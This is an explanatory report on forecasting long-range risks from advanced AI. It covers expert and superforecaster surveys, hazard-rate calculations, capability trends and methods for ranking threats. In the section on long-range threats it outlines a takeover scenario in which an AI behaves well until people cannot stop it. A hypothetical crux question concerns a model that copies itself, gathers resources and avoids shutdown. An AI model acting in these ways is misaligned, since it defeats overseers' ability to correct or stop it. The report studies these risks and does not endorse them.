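# Estimating long-range threats from advanced AI and protecting future people

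## What is being estimated, and why it is hard

Estimating long-range threats from AI means trying to work out how likely AI is to cause harm that lasts for decades or centuries, and what people alive now could do about it. Most of the estimates are probabilities, such as the chance of human extinction by 2100 or the chance that a dictatorship armed with AI never falls. Most people who give these numbers will not live to see them checked, but governments that want to prevent the harm have to decide what to do before anyone knows how accurate the estimates were.

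### The outcomes

Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work, including AI research. Others use different thresholds, often under the name artificial general intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, defines it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Forecasts differ by decades depending on the definition. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited in the report, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines, was 2116.

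"AI risk" covers at least four outcomes, which people often run together.

A global catastrophe is an event in which more than 10% of the people alive (over 800 million today) die within five years. Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI model to design a virus that kills a billion people in two years. This would be a global catastrophe, but nothing worse if the survivors contain the virus and rebuild.

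An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. A virus that killed everyone would be one example.

Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of control over its own future, with or without deaths. It could happen without deaths if AI systems ran the companies, ministries and armies while people lived comfortably on what the systems allotted them but could not regain control through votes or strikes. People disagree about whether this would also be an existential catastrophe because they disagree about how good a future humanity could still have under such an arrangement.

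Lock-in is a state of the world, such as a regime or a set of values, that becomes almost impossible to change. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a dangerous group that uses AI to gain unprecedented power over other people and then keep it. This would be lock-in without machines taking over, because some humans would still be in charge. Lock-in can also be good, as with a constitution that made slavery impossible for ever.

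Several studies have put numbers on such outcomes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for domain experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two). *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* summarises the results. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the institute's 2023 follow-up, in which eleven people worried about AI worked with eleven sceptics. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces a question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, set a far lower threshold for "catastrophic".

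| Outcome in the question | Cause and period | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm, such as over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion lost | AI, next five years | At least 10% for each of 18 kinds of risk out of 24 | *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* |
| Over 10% of people die within five years | Any cause, by 2100 | Experts 20%, superforecasters 9% | *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* |
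| Human extinction | Any cause, by 2100 | Experts 6%, superforecasters 1% | *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* |
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | AI, by 2100 | Concerned group 20%, sceptics 0.12% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | AI, no end date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
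| Extinction, a major fall in population, or very low well-being | AI, next 1,000 years | Concerned group 40%, sceptics 30% | Forecasting Research Institute |

Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought extinction was one-ninth as likely as a global catastrophe. The gap between the 2023 groups' estimates nearly closes when the question widens from extinction and collapse by 2100 to a broader set of harms over a thousand years.

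No row covers lock-in on its own, partly for a practical reason. Josh Rosenberg, who worked on the 2023 study, gave its definition of existential catastrophe in forum replies collected as *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*. The definition included only extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", in which annual world output stays under $1 trillion, or the population stays under one million, for a million years. The team had found "unrecoverable dystopia" and the loss of humanity's long-term potential too hard to turn into questions that forecasters could answer. An AI takeover that left a growing economy and billions of people alive would therefore not count toward either the 20% or the 0.12% estimate.

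### Why centuries come into it

The effects of most events fade. People rebuild bombed cities, repeal bad taxes and forget scandals. An effect that shrinks by 5% a year has lost 99% of its size after ninety years, so for most decisions, ignoring the year 2300 makes little difference. The effects of extinction don't fade, because nobody remains to undo it. Neither do those of lock-in, by definition, though whether any real regime could last for centuries is disputed. If AI can cause either, a decision about AI in the next few years could matter to people born in 2300 about as much as to people born in 2050.

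Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism is the view that it matters most, because so many people may live later. Many people who worry about AI hold neither view, since a disaster within twenty years would harm people already alive.

### Three kinds of not knowing

A roulette wheel with 37 pockets is an example of ordinary risk. The casino does not know where the ball will land, but it knows the exact odds and can plan its profits around them.

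When a vaccine is new, doctors are uncertain how often it will cause a serious reaction. The rate might be one recipient in ten thousand or one in a million. But they agree on what they are measuring and how to measure it, and each further batch of patients narrows the range.

Deep uncertainty exists when people cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. All three disagreements arise in estimating long-range AI risk. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Different definitions explain some of this disagreement, but much of it remains when people use the same definitions.

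The 2023 collaboration was a fair attempt to resolve the disagreement through argument. Over eight weeks, sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on it and concerned participants 31, and each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, which was still more than 160 times higher. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the larger, earlier tournament, neither specialists nor superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views after four months of discussion.

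The two groups in 2023 seem to have disagreed more because they chose different models than because they lacked facts. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both are real patterns in the past, and there is no agreed rule for deciding which one AI belongs to. The question also involves values. The Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which futures with AI are good and which are bad.

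### From one year to a century

A probability needs a period attached, and different studies use different periods. The hazard rate makes them comparable. It is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Call it f. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − f. If f stays the same, the chance of getting through T years is (1 − f)^T, and the cumulative risk is whatever remains:

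**1 − (1 − f)^T**

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues use nuclear war as an example in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. A 1% chance each year gives a 63.4% chance of at least one such war in a century. People commonly get this wrong by adding the hundred yearly chances, which gives 100%, or by averaging them, which gives 1%. Adding is nearly right over short periods (over five years, the sum is 5% and the correct figure is 4.9%) but badly wrong over long ones.

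The formula can also convert a cumulative risk into a yearly one. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next decade at 10%. The constant yearly risk that produces this is 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%. If that yearly risk stayed the same for a century, the total risk would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

That last step causes most of the difficulty, because a constant rate is itself a forecast. Tetlock and colleagues say the 63.4% holds only if the years are independent and the underlying rate does not drift. AI may well violate both conditions. The danger may be concentrated in the decade when people first build advanced systems and have not yet learned to control them. If the risk is the same 10% for that decade, then falls to 0.05% a year for the other ninety years, the century's risk is about 14%. The same ten-year forecast is therefore compatible with a century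 risk of 14%, with 65% if the rate stays constant, and with higher figures if the rate climbs as the systems grow stronger. When the rate varies, the total risk is one minus the product of each year's chance of survival.

The groups in the 2023 study clearly did not assume a constant rate. The concerned participants gave a 40% chance of severe harm from AI over a thousand years. At a constant rate, that would be about 0.05% a year and less than 4% by 2100. Yet their median for extinction or collapse alone by 2100 was 20%. They expected the danger to come early, while the sceptics spread it more evenly over the thousand years.

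Yearly risks are not independent when the forecaster is unsure of the rate, because each year without the event is some evidence that the rate is low. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be zero or 2% a year. Putting the average rate of 1% into the formula gives a risk of 63.4% over a century. The correct figure is the average of the two century-long risks, 0% and 86.7%, which is about 43%. Using an average rate in the formula therefore overstates the risk, and the overstatement grows with uncertainty about the rate.

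### How soon it could begin

A threat with long-range effects can still start soon. Both groups in the 2023 study thought AI would very likely outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

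The best-known measure of the pace comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times skilled people on each task, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success against the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, which a model often finishes several times faster than a person would. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, the horizon would reach two working weeks in about half a year. Sarma and colleagues write that planners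 who assume advanced AI will arrive slowly would have to revise their assumptions once models can complete multi-week software projects on their own.

But real projects are messier than test tasks, and the measure relies heavily on software work that a computer can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, although the newest models had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it within a year. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with what OpenAI and Google report about work inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

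There is also evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises a METR investigation of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It found that capabilities there advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that project, reasons that the researchers themselves must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Because capability depends on computing power as well as software, software progress would have to be two to three times as fast. Software progress in turn depends on experiments as well as labour. If those count equally, labour has to rise by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times, and Cotra settles on roughly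 ten because good ideas get harder to find. This estimate depends on a simple model, and outsiders cannot check the initial finding that progress doubled in speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Even on the slower estimates, an irreversible change could begin within the careers of today's officials, so the work of estimating it must begin before forecasting methods mature. That work follows a fixed order. People look for future threats, assign them probabilities by asking forecasters and building models, and check those probabilities against the record of earlier forecasts. They then estimate how long an action's effects would last, decide how much future people count, choose among policies while the probabilities are still uncertain, and act.

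## Finding threats before they arrive

Researchers look for future threats in roughly this order. They compile the threats that others have described, watch for early signs of new ones, ask a panel of experts to rank the threats they have found, write scenarios, and reason backwards from irreversible outcomes to possible causes. Sudden threats, such as an engineered pandemic, tend to appear at every step, but gradual disempowerment is harder to detect because no single event triggers it.

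*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose their influence over society without any AI system rebelling or suddenly improving. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep humans in charge lose business to firms that don't. Wages shrink, and strikes and boycotts lose their force. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies can spend their profits lobbying for rules that favour more automation. Eventually, people can no longer command resources or influence decisions, and may struggle to feed themselves.

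### Compiling known threats

The easiest step is to collect what others have already written. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* takes its list of risks from a database by Slattery and colleagues, who extracted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and found that most fitted into 24 categories. The categories range from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals.

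A compilation misses threats that nobody has published, and its categories can split a threat that spans several of them. Gradual disempowerment, for example, is divided among "loss of human agency", "power centralization", "competitive dynamics" and "economic and cultural devaluation of human effort". Someone who rates these risks one at a time may never consider what happens when they reinforce each other.

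Besides gradual disempowerment, four threats matter most over the long range. (A human group that seized power with AI would be a further route to lock-in.)

In an AI takeover scenario, developers reward a system for behaviour that looks right, and it acquires aims that differ from theirs. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, so a capable system would have reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it. Experts disagree about whether training produces such aims. One expert in the 2026 study attributed the harm to human values absorbed by the model, and denied that AI has goals of its own.

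People can misuse AI to make weapons of mass harm even if the AI has no harmful aims of its own. AI gives a small group knowledge that used to require a trained team, such as how to make a virus more contagious. More people can then attempt mass murder, which raises the chance that at least one of them succeeds.

A state that is losing the AI race could start a war while it still can if it expects its rival to become able to disable its nuclear forces. AI in military command could also shorten the time for decisions, leaving officers fewer minutes to recognise a false alarm.

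Large-scale suffering could occur in a future where humanity survives. Industrial farming grew because it was cheap, without anyone setting out to make animals suffer. If some AI systems can suffer, companies might likewise run billions of copies in bad conditions because it is cheap. They have no accepted test for detecting that suffering.

### Watching for weak signals

Horizon scanning is a regular search of research papers, company reports and news for early, ambiguous signs of change. Analysts log each sign, ask which threat it would fit, and look for other evidence before issuing a warning. Scanning can catch developments too recent to appear in any compilation.

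The search for threats from AI has to be frequent. Sarma and colleagues note that the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 needed two updates before the end of the year. They recommend tracking several indicators at once, including the length of tasks AI agents can complete, scores on private tests, and researchers' accounts of how much AI helps them.

Scanning also produces false alarms. In January 2026, Moltbook, a social network of more than a million AI agents, drew wide attention. Security researchers then found that people had directed much of the activity.

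One signal to watch for gradual disempowerment is workers' share of national income. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60% of US output for over a century. Suppose it starts to fall by half a percentage point a year, while ordinary booms and recessions move it by two points either way. A recession could explain the two-point drop after four years, but the trend would be hard to deny after twelve, when the share is down six points. By then, firms may have stopped training people for the jobs they expected to automate, which would make the change harder to undo.

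### Ranking threats with a panel

Scanning and compiling both identify more threats than anyone can work on, so the next step is to rank them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately and anonymously, read one another's reasons, and may then revise their answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous expert to sway the others.

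The 272 panellists came from 37 countries. Each had at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. They gave their first answers in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November; 214 completed all three rounds. They rated only risks on which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

For each risk, panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. They did this once on the assumption of business as usual, with no additional precautions against AI risk, and once assuming that governments and companies took "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones. These five risks had the highest average severity:

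| Risk | Average severity under business as usual (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe under business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
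| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The order within the top five means little, since the scores are almost equal and the intervals overlap. For AI that pursues its own goals, the panel's estimated chance of catastrophe fell from about 17% to 9% with precautions. The estimates with precautions were higher for environmental harm (12%) and for inequality and unemployment (11%). These estimates can't be combined into a probability of at least one catastrophe, because the panel did not estimate how much the risks overlap.

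Panellists also rated AI users and the affected public as the most vulnerable groups, and information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. They gave most of the responsibility for acting to governments, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI.

The main weakness is the severity scale, whose top level put authoritarian lock-in alongside a million deaths and $100 billion in losses. Over five years, $100 billion is $20 billion a year, and one panellist wrote that AI financial scams already exceeded that. Fraud alone could therefore count as a catastrophe on this scale. The study concedes that lock-in might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million.

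Averaging the levels can also rank a potentially catastrophic risk below a much less severe one. A risk that is certain to do "substantial" harm, which means at most 99 casualties, scores 3.0. A risk with a one-in-four chance of catastrophe, and otherwise negligible harm, could kill millions but scores only 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2.0.

The panel was also partly self-selected, 79% of it came from Europe or North America, and its members were specialists without a tested record in forecasting. Self-selection could have biased the panel toward alarm, since people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do.

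The five-year limit has the opposite effect on slow threats, because most of their harm would come later. One panellist, rating "loss of human agency", gave catastrophe a 10% chance because of gradual disempowerment and the lock-in of values. Another expected people to neglect loss of agency over the next five years, when they might still be able to prevent the worst. The study also asked about AI welfare, but the scale did not cover harm to AI systems. The researchers left those ratings out of the main figures and warned against reading the low scores as a judgement that the risk is unimportant.

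### What an open question measures

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that let researchers name threats unprompted, which a panel working from a fixed list cannot do. The team, from University College London, emailed 99,516 published AI researchers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They sorted 3,718 answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" by hand, giving each up to three labels. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4%.

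The team presents the last figure as a corrective to the attention that long-term risks receive. The figure is good evidence of what worries researchers most, but an open question about their greatest worry does not measure how likely they think any risk is. Suppose all 3,718 respondents named misinformation because they were sure AI would spread it, but also gave extinction a 5% chance. The survey would record 0% for existential risk. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, makes a similar distinction in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, writing that the answers are valuable as a picture of how researchers perceive risk, not as predictions.

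Existential risk was labelled separately from "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). The four labels add up to 10.4%, close to the figure for malicious use, though some answers may have two of the labels and some have nothing to do with catastrophe.

Closed questions have their own bias. The 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers came from asking directly about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his objection that asking such questions promotes the idea they ask about. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, addresses the related suspicion that worried people were more likely to respond. It reports that researchers who had thought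 little or not at all about the subject also had a median of 5%. That is strong evidence against the suspicion, but it does not answer Dietterich's objection, because people who have not thought about a question may be the most easily led by its wording.

AI Impacts also points out that its survey had a 15% response rate, compared with 4% for UCL's. O'Donovan and colleagues put the UCL rate at 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey, but the responses they analysed come to 4.3% of the people they emailed. The result can depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave an average of 50.5% on a slightly altered version of the extinction question, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI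 experts least familiar with safety research were the least worried. Reading the research may have persuaded the others, or they may have read it because they were already worried.

The two surveys are compatible. Many researchers seem to give extinction a small but real probability, and few of them consider it their main worry.

### Writing scenarios

Unlike a ranking or a survey, a scenario describes how a threat could unfold, in enough detail for readers to question each step.

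Sarma and colleagues at RAND argue that governments should use forecasts to choose and structure scenarios, and should not plan around a single predicted date. They take defence planning as their model. Officers prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because such a war is plausible, would matter enormously, and takes a long time to prepare for. A bare forecast would give these officers little help, because they could not learn from a 20% chance of some event whether a particular action would lower it to 10% or leave it unchanged. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how soon advanced AI would arrive under different levels of investment.

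For a labour ministry, this would mean asking what it needed to have ready if AI could do most office work by 2029, and then asking the same for 2045. It could start preparing for both dates without deciding which was more likely. The method still requires some judgement of probability, because someone has to decide which scenarios are plausible, and a ministry with ten scenarios and money for three plans has to weigh them. The argument for this method is strongest where the first preparations are cheap.

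Scenarios show aspects of gradual disempowerment that economic statistics could hide. Kulveit and colleagues describe two versions. In the milder one, people live well on dividends or a basic income while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. Output grows quickly, so the usual measures look excellent. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities.

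But a scenario writer can easily leave out opposition. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises this scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses. In both, every feedback loop makes matters worse and nobody organises a movement that changes the outcome, although resistance has often altered the course of new technologies.

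The criticism is fair, although Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and stop the process. They answer that voters, workers and consumers would all lose influence together, so none could make up for the others' weakness. That explains how resistance could fail but does not show that it would. Jedlička does not show that it would succeed, either. A better set of scenarios would include one in which mass opposition halts automation and one in which the conflict turns violent.

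### Working backwards

The last step is to start from an outcome that people could not undo and work out what would have to be true just before it. This suits threats that could begin in many ways, because it does not require guessing the first event.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents gradual loss of control as a flowchart in which capable AI comes into wide use, displaces people from jobs, and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. Working backward from the last step reveals conditions that the chart omits. People without wages could still live on investments or state benefits, so destitution also requires that most people own little and that governments fail to support them. A government could go on failing to support them only if voters could not replace it.

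The backward search shows that mass unemployment need not lead to destitution if citizens keep real control of their government, a condition missing from the forward story. This suggests that voters would be wise to secure that control before they lose the bargaining power that comes from their labour.

Working backwards can only find the causes of outcomes that someone has already thought of. It also doesn't show how likely each path is, and a neat chain of causes can seem more probable than it is.

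### Sorting the list

A planner can sort the results by severity, reversibility and warning time. Warning time is the interval between a sign clear enough to act on and the point after which action no longer works. The entries below are judgements based on the causal stories, so different stories would change some of them.

| Threat | Worst outcome | Could people reverse it? | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
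| AI takeover | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No | Possibly none, if the systems hide their aims |
| Weapons of mass harm | Billions of deaths, perhaps extinction | Yes, if enough people survive | Weeks at most, once a pandemic begins |
| War between major powers | Billions of deaths | Mostly, over decades | Months of crisis, or minutes after a false alarm |
| Gradual disempowerment | Permanent disempowerment | Early on, but not later | Years, but with ambiguous signs |
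| Large-scale suffering | Vast suffering that continues indefinitely | Yes, if those in power want to | Unknown for AI systems |

A slow threat can still leave too little time to respond. Suppose the fall in workers' share of income becomes undeniable in year 12, people lose the ability to reverse it in year 15, and reform takes eight years. That gives three years of usable warning. A government that waits for certainty finishes its reform in year 20, five years too late. To finish in time, it would have to start by year 7, when the evidence is still ambiguous.

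When people list threats, vivid ones also crowd out slow ones. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that its severity levels may be easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social change. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when panellists chose their top concerns but only twentieth by severity, perhaps because the severity scale missed part of what worried them. A separate list for slow threats, with a longer time limit, would stop them from competing directly with bioweapons.

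No such fix exists for threats that nobody has imagined. The panel's 24 categories were set before its members saw them, and even the UCL survey could record only what respondents had in mind. Jedlička proposes that the expectation of advanced AI could cause upheaval before anyone has built it, a threat that has no category of its own among the 24. There are presumably others. But some precautions don't depend on identifying the cause. Stored food, for example, would help survivors of a war, a pandemic or a disaster that nobody had listed.

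## Asking experts and forecasters for probabilities

Researchers can't calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe from how often one has happened in the past, so most published probabilities come from asking people. Elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting people's probability estimates and combining them. The structure guards against errors that aren't specific to AI. For example, people anchor on the first number they hear, and two people often answer the same question with different events in mind.

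### The procedure

One well-developed method is the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Mark Burgman, Anca Hanea and others developed it for ecology and biosecurity, where officials often have to act against a pest or disease before they have good data.

Before the four steps begin, an organiser fixes the outcome and the date. Suppose a health ministry wants the probability that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2100. It has to decide whether "causes" covers a pandemic whose makers used a chatbot for a small part of the work. Small details of wording can determine whether an event counts. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that, two days after the survey closed, the US government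 suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, so someone who had predicted it exactly would have received no credit.

The organiser then chooses the panel, favouring variety over eminence because Burgman found that status and years of experience are poor guides to how well someone estimates. The ministry's panel might consist of a virologist, two AI researchers, a historian and a superforecaster.

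Panellists first investigate alone. Each gives a lowest plausible probability, a highest plausible probability and a best guess, in that order, because people who start with a best guess tend to set too narrow a range around it. Suppose the five best guesses are 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 40% and 50%.

The organiser then displays the answers without names, and the panel discusses them to find misread questions and evidence that only one person had. Panellists don't have to agree. In this example, the panellist who answered 40% turns out to have counted any pandemic in which someone had used AI for anything. Everyone then estimates again in private, so that nobody has to back down in public. That panellist lowers the estimate to 20%, and the others keep theirs. Finally, the organiser aggregates the five estimates and reports their spread.

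None of the large studies of AI risk follows this procedure exactly. Surveys of AI researchers usually stop after the first private answer, so respondents never find out that they read the question differently from one another.

### How wording moves the answers

The largest source of evidence on how question wording affects answers is the survey AI Impacts ran in October 2023, which drew 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe giving different versions of a question to random subsets of respondents. Large differences between the subsets' answers should therefore come from differences in the questions.

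The survey's date for a 50% chance was 2047 when the question was about machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 when it was about every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should already be able to do every job. In both versions, respondents were told to think about feasibility, not adoption, so employers' reluctance to use the machines does not explain the gap.

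Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap. Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the question about tasks. They answered the question about occupations after considering truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers one by one, and naming a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about a hard case first may well have led them to give later dates. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

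A subtler change also had a large effect. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of machines outperforming people at every task to reach a given level, such as 50%. Others estimated the chance of this happening within a given number of years, such as twenty. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, while the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years.

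The forecast dates also changed quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for tasks moved from 2060 to 2047 and the date for occupations from 2164 to 2116. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a further survey from 2024 and summarizes its message as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 2047 date comes from opinions collected in October 2023, so it may not match what researchers think now.

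The answers about extinction were steadier, though not quite coherent. Adding "within the next 100 years" to the general question about extinction or permanent disempowerment left the median at 5%. Asking specifically about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans being unable to control AI raised it to 10%. That is only one way AI could cause these outcomes, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

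Respondents also divided 100 percentage points among five possible long-run effects, from extremely good to extremely bad, of machines that outperform people at every task. The worst category, which gave human extinction as its example, received a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. The general question about extinction had the same median but a mean of 16.2%. People seem to give fewer very high answers when they have to take the points from other outcomes.

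Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take part, objected to the survey's focus on extinction. According to Scientific American, he also complained that some questions required respondents to assume that someone will build machines able to outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. The question with five outcomes does require this assumption, but the extinction questions behind the 5% headline mention only "future AI advances".

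His doubt that most respondents carried out a careful risk analysis is harder to answer. He points out that nobody asked them to justify their numbers. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who took part and later regretted it, adds that the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies that it is worth knowing whether AI researchers are concerned about existential risk. This is a good reason to run the survey, but it supports reading the 5% as a summary of one profession's opinion. Grace and colleagues themselves warn that AI researchers may lack general forecasting skill.

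### What months of argument changed

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, participants spent four months making forecasts, first alone and then in teams, where they argued and wrote down their reasons. The organisers could not reward accuracy about 2100, so for distant questions they also asked participants to predict other forecasters' answers, which could be scored immediately.

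| Group | Global catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | About 2% | 0.38% (0.10–0.75) |
| AI experts | 12% | 3% (0.49–10.00) |

The intervals show how far each median might have moved if the organisers had drawn a different group of similar people. The AI experts' interval is so wide that it slightly overlaps the superforecasters'. Specialists in nuclear and biological risk put extinction from AI at 2%, and people who study existential risk in general put it at 4.75%.

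The two groups in the table disagreed much more about how likely an AI catastrophe was than about how likely such a catastrophe was to include extinction. Dividing each group's probability of extinction by its probability of catastrophe gives about one in five for the superforecasters and one in four for the AI experts. Neither group has been clearly more accurate on the questions that have resolved so far, so their track records don't settle the remaining disagreement.

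At the end of the institute's 2023 collaboration, the sceptics put the risk at 0.12% and the concerned group put it at 20%. The organisers looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds. Each participant estimated the probability that some event would happen by 2030, then the risk if it did and if it did not.

Suppose the event is that, by 2030, an independent tester finds a model that can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A concerned participant gives this a 60% chance, and would put the risk at 24% if it happened and 14% if it did not. The weighted average is 0.6 × 24% + 0.4 × 14% = 20%, so the answers are consistent. A sceptic gives the event a 20% chance, and would put the risk at 0.4% if it happened and 0.05% if it did not, which averages 0.12%. If the event happens, the sceptic's estimate more than triples, but the gap between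 the two estimates grows from 19.9 percentage points to 23.6. If it does not, the gap shrinks to about 14 points.

Those figures are invented, but the question about self-copying was one of the strongest cruxes in the study. Participants' answers implied that resolving it would close the gap by about 5%, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for a typical pair. The sceptics were mostly unmoved by theoretical arguments and wanted evidence that dangerous behaviour had been demonstrated or lethal technologies had been developed. The concerned group's best questions were about whether researchers could make AI systems reliably pursue the aims people gave them.

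So nothing the participants expected to learn by 2030 would resolve most of their disagreement. A government that waits for the two sides to agree will probably still be waiting in 2030. The cruxes could still be useful to it, because a test whose result would triple a sceptic's estimate is worth funding even if the new estimate is below 1%.

### The 2026 panel

The newest large source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025 and plans to run until 2028. It repeatedly surveys more than 300 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can track how their views change and eventually score the early forecasts.

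Its ninth round ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked about catastrophe under two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these chances of AI causing a global catastrophe:

| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
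| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Implied yearly risk if slow | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Implied yearly risk if rapid | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

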